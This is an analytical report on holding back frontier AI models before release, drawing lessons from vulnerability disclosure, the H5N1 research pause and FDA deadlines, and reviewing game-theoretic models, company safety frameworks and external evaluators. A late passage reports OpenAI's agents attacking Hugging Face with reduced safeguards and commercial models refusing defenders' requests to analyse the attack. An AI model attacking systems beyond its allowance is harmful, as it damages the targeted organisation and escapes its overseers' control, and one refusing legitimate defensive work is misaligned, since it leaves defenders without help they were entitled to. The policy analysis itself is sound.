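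Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw it reports. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, although it may allow 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, the team has also been testing a policy of naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details (Willis, 2025).

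Most vendors meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the team's first 154 repaired flaws within 90 days. According to a 2019 count quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*, vendors fixed 1,224 of 1,434 flaws within 90 days and 174 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the other 36 with no patch available. Schoen (2022) reports that, of 346 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and vendors later fixed, 84% were fixed within 90 days, 10% in the grace period and 5% later. The figure of 97.7% in Willis (2020) evidently includes the grace period, since the share fixed within 90 days has stayed at about 85%. The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

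The 36 flaws published without a patch help explain the good record, because they showed vendors that the team would enforce its deadline. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports more urgently than other people's for this reason. The figures are therefore evidence of what a deadline achieves when the finder enforces it, and weaker evidence about software flaws in general.

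Project Glasswing also put repair before exposure, giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use anything similar. But Project Zero's deadline applies to the company that has to make the repairs, and an outsider enforces it. When a developer holds back a model, it builds the safeguards, judges them and chooses the release date itself. A vendor that fears publication hurries its patch, whereas a developer committed to a launch date has a reason to release the model with unfinished safeguards. A good patch also removes a flaw permanently, while testers of AI models keep finding new ways past safeguards that developers have already repaired.

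### Meltdown and Spectre

The largest test of coordinated disclosure concerned Meltdown and Spectre, processor design flaws that could let one program read another's data. Google's researchers told Intel about them in June 2017. The companies first accepted Google's usual 90-day wait before disclosure, then agreed to extend it to 9 January 2018 because the problem was so extensive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*, which draws on the companies' letters to US lawmakers.

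There is no public list of everyone who knew about Meltdown before it was disclosed. TechTarget's *Huge coordinated vulnerability disclosure needed for Meltdown* puts the number at "dozens of organizations". They found out at different times. Marty Puranik, head of the hosting company Atlantic.net, told All About Circuits he believed that Google, Amazon and Intel had known since about June and most others only since just after Christmas.

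Intel chose whom to tell about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws partly by commercial relationship. TechSpot's *Intel warned Chinese companies about CPU vulnerabilities before US government* reports that Intel told customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, before it told the US government. Jake Williams, a security researcher, thought the Chinese government had almost certainly found out too, though nobody has produced evidence of this. US-CERT heard on 3 January, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Intel said it had seen no need to tell the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws.

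The repair work revealed the secret because Linux developers write their code in public, and they had begun to change how the core of the system handles memory. *14th January 2018* (Willison, 2018) quotes an observer who recognised the change as a security patch being prepared against a deadline. The technology site The Register published the story on 2 January, and Intel confirmed it the next day, according to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*. By then, outsiders were publishing code that demonstrated the attack. Google released its details six days early, which the security company Flashpoint describes as breaking the embargo, although little was still secret.

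Open-source software has this weakness in ordinary cases too. By Schoen's figures, fixes for three open-source browsers took an average of 37 days to reach users after appearing in the public code. An attacker could use that time to work out the flaw. Firefox's developers deliberately delay adding security fixes to the public code.

The embargo's early end caused some confusion. Juejin's *是什么使得 Spectre 漏洞被整整隐藏了 7 个月才被爆出*, a repost of a press article from that month, reports that people disagreed about which chips were vulnerable, antivirus programs blocked some patches by mistake, and vendors had to stop distributing others. But Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* points out that Microsoft already had fixes for 41 of its 45 supported versions of Windows. The embargo was still a good result, because dozens of organisations kept a very valuable secret for about seven months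 and lost it only a week before the agreed date.

AI developers can't count on the same result, because they would be protecting access to a model rather than information about flaws. An expert who knew roughly where the processor flaws were could reconstruct them from a hint. News that a model exists does not let anyone run it, so a developer can keep withholding the model after the kind of leak that ended this embargo. But the companies that knew about Meltdown needed only information to write their patches, whereas Glasswing's partners needed to use the model itself, so each had a working account that an intruder could use.

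### The pause in research on H5N1 flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. In late 2011, two teams found ways to make it spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers, in case somebody used them to start a pandemic.

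On 20 January 2012, both journals published *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), a letter with 39 signatories announcing a voluntary 60-day pause. The board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. The signatories agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, including experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, found only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, a moratorium on some recombinant DNA work from 1974 to 1976.

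Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reports that the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to agree on which details to publish and who should see the rest. Sixty days was too short, and in February a World Health Organization meeting recommended extending the pause. Governments then had to decide how laboratories should contain such viruses.

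Canada required the highest level of containment, level 4, for research on the transmission of H5N1 avian flu, while a Dutch commission concluded that an enhanced form of level 3 was still adequate. By October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that professionals had carefully analysed the risks and the work should resume. The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 with another letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They accepted that the research carried risks but argued that the benefits were greater, because a virus that spreads between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. They also recognised that some countries might insist on level 4.

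The pause lasted a year, about six times as long as planned, and no signatory is known to have broken it. The agreement restricted further experiments but did not keep the results secret. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers came out in full that May and June. Pausing experiments was easier than permanently withholding results that reviewers and editors had already read.

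After the January 2013 letter, researchers in the United States still waited for the government to finish its own rules for funding such work. In October 2014, the government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted that halt in December 2017, when it had a new review process.

The two teams that called for the pause had already made their discovery and submitted their papers, so they risked less than a laboratory still trying to catch up. AI developers have likewise found it easiest to wait when they already had a new model on sale, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

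But virologists depend on grants rather than sales, and much of that money comes from governments. A laboratory that ignored the pause would have risked losing its funding and its access to journals. A frontier developer raises its money from investors and customers, who often reward it for releasing models first. The pause also stopped the research itself, so it is closer to OpenAI's suspension of training after the Hugging Face break-in than to an ordinary hold, in which staff can keep using the model.

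### Drugs approved close to a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug after the company has tested it on people, usually for five to ten years. Since 1992, companies have paid fees towards the cost of these reviews. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, now 10 months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months in 2012–2022.

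In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. No law requires the FDA to meet the deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, but missing it too often could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

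*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) begins by using the timing of 1,034 drug approvals from 1950 to 2008 to estimate, for each month of a review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For urgent drugs under the six-month deadline, that rate was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. This peak did not occur before the deadlines existed.

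Among 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with all the others. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, the year and the company's experience.

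Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues, Lanthier and Temple, disputed the 2008 result that same year. Nardinelli and Lanthier later contributed to *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used the agency's own database. According to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug regulation, the study found that nearness to the deadline did not predict boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. A month earlier, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by an independent team that included Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital, had found an association between nearness to the deadline and later safety events.

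| Study | Drugs | What it counted | Drugs approved near the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | new boxed warnings | odds 3.27 times as high |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | safety withdrawals | odds 6.92 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues | more than 200 | boxed warnings and safety withdrawals | no association |
| *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* | 222 | withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety notices | rate 1.90 times as high |

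The estimate for withdrawals is the least reliable because withdrawals are rare. Schick and colleagues had only 11 in their data, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result a great deal. Downing's team had 123 safety events, but only three were withdrawals, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017). The team's estimate of 1.90 has a margin of error from 1.19 to 3.05.

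None of this proves that haste caused the harm, since difficult cases may take reviewers up to the deadline. The Downing team also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events, which fits that explanation. If speed alone were the problem, those drugs should have had more.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) offer evidence of hasty drug approvals that does not depend on the FDA's deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reported side effects, including deaths. The December drugs were no more novel or complex than others. Cohen and colleagues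 think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. They could not measure how much patients gained from earlier access, so faster approval might still have been better overall.

Research on how approval deadlines affect drug safety is thin. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies on the subject. Carpenter led five of them, and most of the 15 measured the speed of decisions rather than their quality. Deadlines seem more likely to have a moderate effect on safety than none, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

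Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might rush. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty comes quickly, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A company with a launch date has the same incentives, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The comparison with AI breaks down because an FDA reviewer reads evidence that took years to gather, while outside testers of a frontier model have to produce much of their evidence during the review. A short deadline therefore reduces the evidence they can collect as well as the time they have to think about it.

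### End dates, partners, rivals and the law

| | Meltdown and Spectre | H5N1 pause | FDA review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned length | 90 days, extended to 9 January 2018 | 60 days | 10 months, or six for urgent drugs |
| Actual length | about seven months | about a year | median of 9.9 months, 2012 to 2022 |
| Who could end it | any organisation that knew | the researchers, within their countries' rules | the FDA |
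| What ended it | public patches and a press report | completed reviews in several countries | the FDA's decision |
| What reached outsiders | details for dozens of organisations | both papers, in full | the drug itself, for patients in trials |

A fixed date seems to work better for repairs than for judgements about safety. Project Zero can set a deadline because a vendor either has a patch or doesn't. The H5N1 researchers misjudged how long governments would need, but this did little harm because they were willing to extend the pause. For a model, a minimum period (as in the EU code) is safer than a maximum (as in the White House order), because nobody has to rush to finish by the end of a minimum.

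The information or ability each party had mattered more than the number of parties. Dozens of organisations kept the processor flaws secret for months, and the leak came from work they had to do in public. The H5N1 pause required agreement only from the people able to do the experiments, who were few enough to sign one letter. There are even fewer frontier developers, so their number alone would not prevent them from agreeing to wait.

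AI developers would have more to gain than chip makers or virologists by breaking an agreement to wait. A chip maker that revealed the Meltdown processor flaw early would have exposed its own customers to attack, and a virologist who resumed paused research early could have won scientific credit but no market. An AI developer that releases a model while its rivals wait can start taking their customers the same day.

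The law bans all drug companies from selling an unapproved drug, even if the FDA misses its review deadline, so a company that waits does not lose sales to a competitor that skipped the review. The White House order on AI models contains no such ban.

A legal bar moves much of the pressure to hurry from the company to the regulator, whom patients and industry then blame for delays. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or having officials review some drugs from busy periods a second time before giving final approval.

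## How rivals' releases change the case for waiting

If a rival releases a similar model during a hold, the waiting developer loses part of its lead. The hold may also protect the public less, since attackers can use the rival's model instead.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's nearest rival will need another 13 weeks to match its new model. If the developer withholds the model for six weeks and the rival does not wait, the developer has seven weeks alone on the market instead of 13. The hold uses 46% of the lead (6 ÷ 13).

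If the rival also holds its model back, the developer's lead on the market is its original lead, minus the length of its own hold, plus the length of the rival's.

| Situation | Original lead | Developer's hold | Rival's hold | Lead on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival does not wait | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | none | 7 weeks (46% used) |
| Rival waits half as long | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 10 weeks (23% used) |
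| Rival waits equally long | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 13 weeks (none used) |
| Developer has a short lead | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | none | 2 weeks behind |
| Developer is already behind | 4 weeks behind | 6 weeks | none | 10 weeks behind |

With several rivals, the result depends on whichever releases first. If five equally close rivals wait six weeks and a sixth does not, the developer still loses 46% of its lead. If all the companies wait, none falls behind, but each gives up six weeks of sales. Any one of them could gain six weeks on the others by not waiting, so each has to trust the rest to wait.

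A developer that is already behind its rivals has no lead to give up by waiting, but it may lose more customers as the gap grows. Waiting also achieves less, because the public already has a comparable model. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it ended its hold on the first Claude.

The calculation is about sales. The developer's lead in research shrinks only if it also restricts internal use or training.

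Real leads are hard to measure, but the UK's AISI has estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports AISI's July finding that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. Holding a closed model back for another six weeks would have used 20% to 35% of the newer lag, compared with 14% to 23% of the older one. The trend is uncertain because AISI has not published a model-by-model breakdown for 2025. If the lag is shrinking, a hold of fixed length uses up a growing share of it.

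### Giving defenders the model first

Two papers from 2026 use mathematical models to examine what withholding an AI model achieves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues) compares releasing a model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first. It treats the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond.

The player that commits is a laboratory with a new model. It can release the model publicly, withhold it from everyone, or give it to a defender immediately and to the attacker some number of weeks later. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

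The defender and the attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the defender's patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Once the attacker has an exploit, the damage each week is proportional to the share of users who have not installed the patch.

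The attacker tends to win this race because it has fewer steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues estimate the weekly chance of success at each step, and the average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by that chance. The table shows this calculation for a single flaw, using their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out exploits that attackers derive from patches.

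| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Both sides work faster when both have the better model, but the attacker's head start doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has it, the patch comes first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the model is. In the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 as both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, but falls to 0.26 if the attacker stays one model behind.

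#### The windows it recommends

The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a cost for each week that it keeps the model from the attacker. Landolt and colleagues looked for the window with the highest payoff for each step from one model to the next in a series of five. They repeated the calculation 150 times per step with slightly different capability estimates. The results are for a single flaw.

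| New model | Previous model | Runs in which defenders should go first | Median window | Middle 80% of windows | Attacks averted, compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 8 to 36 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 9 to 25 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 2 to 15 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 9 to 15 weeks | 23% |

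With two flaws instead of one, the best window for Mythos Preview doubles from 12 to 24 weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, but kept the strongest hacking skills restricted for longer. Real defenders have thousands of flaws to repair, so neither figure is a usable estimate of how long a hold should last. Landolt and colleagues claim to have identified a good strategy rather than a precise duration.

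The result also depends on the assumed loss from waiting. The laboratory loses 0.05 units from a week of delay, while the defender loses 1 unit from a week of attack on a completely unpatched flaw. The laboratory gives the defender's losses the same weight as its own. A company that cared less about other people's losses, or had more revenue at stake, would choose a shorter window or none.

Several other inputs are uncertain. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of the weekly success rates, so they asked five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, to estimate them from benchmark results. They took the nine weeks for installing patches from an industry average. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. On the other hand, the attacker cares only about causing damage and ignores its own costs, which probably overstates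 the harm.

Landolt and colleagues consider only one laboratory, and the attacker cannot get the new capability until that laboratory releases it. They leave competition for later work, and this is their most important omission for the question of rivals. With the 13-week lead in the earlier example, a rival's public release would end most of the protection in week 13 of a 24-week window. The developer would then have no security reason to wait the remaining 11 weeks unless the rival's safeguards were effective.

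### When attackers can get a substitute

Commey drops the assumption that attackers depend on one laboratory. In his model, people who cannot use a withheld model may obtain a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's behaviour, buying access through an intermediary or using a rival's release. He compares sophisticated attackers with the many defenders who get no early access, and lets each group find a substitute at its own rate.

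The waiting times are exponential, which means that a group still without a substitute has the same chance of getting one next week however long it has already waited. Commey writes λ (lambda) for a group's rate per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. He also discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho), because early access is worth more than late access. A group's discounted access under restriction, A, is then

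A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

If the discount rate ρ is 1 a year, immediate access to the model is worth 1/ρ = 1. If attackers wait an average of three months and defenders an average of nine, access arrives at a rate of 4 a year for attackers and 4/3 a year for defenders. It is then worth 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 to attackers and (4/3) / (4/3 + 1) = 0.57 to defenders. When the model is withheld, attackers therefore lose 20% of the value of immediate access and defenders lose 43%.

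Restricting a model gives attackers more access than defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster, though the advantage may be small. Commey's illustrative rates imply average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. With a discount rate of 0.35, attackers keep 73% of the value of immediate access and defenders keep 67%.

Commey also calculates how much a release would add to each group's access by a given date. In the three- and nine-month example, attackers have an 86% chance of having a substitute after six months, so releasing the model adds only 14 percentage points to their access. Defenders have a 49% chance, so it adds 51 points. A third group, opportunistic attackers with few resources, may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so a release would add nearly 100 points. A developer could therefore have good reason to keep the model from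 ordinary criminals even if a hold barely slows a foreign intelligence agency.

#### When a head start works

Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. By Commey's formula, with his illustrative deployment time of about five months, six months of early access succeeds 60% of the time if attackers need about a year to find a substitute, and 37% of the time if they need three months. Extending early access would hardly help in the second case. Even unlimited early access would succeed only 38% of the time, because attackers would usually find a substitute before defenders finished.

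Rivals' releases shorten the attackers' wait. A developer that expects a rival's release might do better to help its partners install patches than to delay its own release further. Landolt and colleagues' results also suggest this, since they are most sensitive to how quickly defenders can write and test patches.

#### What the model recommends

Commey ranks four policies by their effect on society as a whole. A developer can keep access under its control, give defenders time before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Public release in his model therefore means publishing the weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic usually release hosted models.

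With his illustrative figures, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both score well above permanent control. He warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded release scored best in 44%, a defender-first window in 31%, control in 18% and minimal restriction in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and control's share rose from 8% to 32% when he widened the range of inputs.

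Control becomes less attractive when attackers can find substitutes faster. But if there are enough opportunistic criminals, or the possible harm is severe and permanent enough, control remains better than release however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Commey's model treats attackers' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent, so it poorly describes a rival's launch, which can give both groups a substitute on the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out such common shocks. He also has no measurements of how long either group takes to find a substitute. The AISI figures do not supply them, because they measure the age gap between two models, not the time someone needs to obtain and use one.

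Restrictions on models have delayed defenders in at least one case. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused requests that contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The delay came from safeguards rather than a withheld release, but the attacking agents were running with reduced safeguards while the defenders' commercial models had the normal ones.

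### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic account for rivals' conduct in their safety frameworks. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards.

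OpenAI's reasoning is that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. It set four conditions for using the clause:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened.
- It must judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
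- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The clause does not mention release dates, but it could shorten a hold, since a developer that needs weaker safeguards can finish them sooner. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. If several developers adopted it, each could lower its requirements a little in response to another's change and judge its own step harmless. OpenAI's fourth condition, which it said was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", prevents it from copying the least careful developer outright, but might not prevent this gradual decline.

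Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. OpenAI does not attach the clause's four conditions to that judgement, so a rival's release could tip a close decision without any public acknowledgement.

These rules may change. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The following month, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. That is stricter than the clause, though he did not say whether Chinese competition could justify more risk.

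### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of protections. The company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its protections fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional commitment to pause.

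Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other developers make them too. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

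The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still deals with rivals, in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor reported in February, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the arithmetic above, Anthropic might therefore wait with a 13-week lead but not with a four-week one. Outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to this, because they cannot see how far its rivals have got, and Anthropic cannot be sure either.

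Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions already allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people had easily come to believe Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how to interpret older statements. One thought it would be strange if a promise to delay when necessary had always meant "unless others are not delaying".

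Critics thought the damage extended beyond Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outside observers believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. In a second post, thezvi called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The post also cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has largely failed if the company does not meet the rules it recommends for the whole industry.

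Anthropic still delayed a release after dropping its pledge. Its staff got their first version of Mythos Preview on the day the new policy took effect, and the company then kept the model from general release for 15 weeks. But it had a lead over its rivals and a reason to wait. The pledge would have mattered most if Anthropic had a dangerous model and a rival close behind.

### Whether caution spreads

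Both policies assume that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Amodei argues that it can also favor caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, other companies adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and good practices attract staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

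Amodei admits that a company following this strategy has more influence over others if it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. On his theory, a developer that withholds a model for so long that it falls behind also sets a weaker example for its rivals. He maintains that a company that is not leading can still influence others to some extent.

There is reasonable evidence that safety documents have spread. Anthropic piloted the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve, eight of which included conditions for halting development. OpenAI stated in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed some of its criteria. Amodei's theory predicts this kind of imitation.

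But market pressure was only one cause. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and California now requires large developers to have one. Publishing a framework also costs a company much less than delaying a product. The twelve policies METR counted included Anthropic's old one, which contained a pledge to pause. Two months after that count, Anthropic dropped the pledge because other companies had not followed its example.

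There is weaker evidence that one laboratory's decision to wait leads others to wait. After Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman and other laboratory chiefs endorsed the idea. Two months later, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both kept releasing advanced models. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, and wrote in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases. But it attributed those requirements to the Hugging Face attack, its own accident, which explains them better than Anthropic's example does.

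The claims about staff and customers rest mainly on Amodei's own experience of recruiting. He gives no figures and does not name the practices that rivals copied. A stronger test would be a case in which one developer lengthened a hold, lost fewer candidates or customers by waiting than its rivals lost by rushing, and then saw a rival lengthen its own hold. Nobody has documented such a case. Anthropic's reputation for caution has not protected it from criticism. Nolan describes mounting complaints from AI safety advocates, whom the company once counted as its closest allies, while it was announcing its release pause.

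OpenAI has put more weight on common rules than on setting an example. In its essay of 30 November, it wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause in training had a "real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It proposed shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage. Amodei published his proposals for legislation the same day, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to expect its example alone to make the others wait.

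## Who can make a developer wait

A developer that delays a release when its rivals don't may lose customers and protect nobody. A rule that bound all of them would solve this problem, but as of 4 December 2026 few of the rules for frontier developers could delay a release. The table lists the rules roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Source of the power | Who decides | What a breach costs | Known use against a model |
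|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | the developer's own leaders | reputation, and possibly a fine in California | several holds, mostly on the developer's own judgement |
| Embedded evaluators | the developer, after the evaluator reports | bad publicity | none |
| White House accord | each company that signed | bad publicity | none |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | a court, at the state attorney general's request | up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat breaches in New York | none, since neither law allows a block |
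| EU AI Act | the European Commission | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | none |
| US export controls | the Commerce Department | fines, and prison for wilful breaches | suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |

### Decisions inside the company

A developer's executives normally have the final say over a release, and they are usually also responsible for the company's sales. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that applied until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together and had to inform the board before going ahead. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework refers the decision to the "appropriate" governance body without naming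 it.

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia set no conditions for halting a release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because the older fields have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall is in things another AI company already does.

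In the study, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who could veto a decision. An outsider who thinks a company released a model too early would therefore struggle to show that the company had broken its own rules.

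Internal oversight was weak too. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in detail.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and some companies have since rewritten their frameworks. A company with a vague framework can still withhold a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require this, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement. In both cases, the company's leaders could have released the model instead.

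### What embedded evaluators can do

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval.

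Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. That right is valuable because Anthropic redacted a lot from METR's study of the company's research speed.

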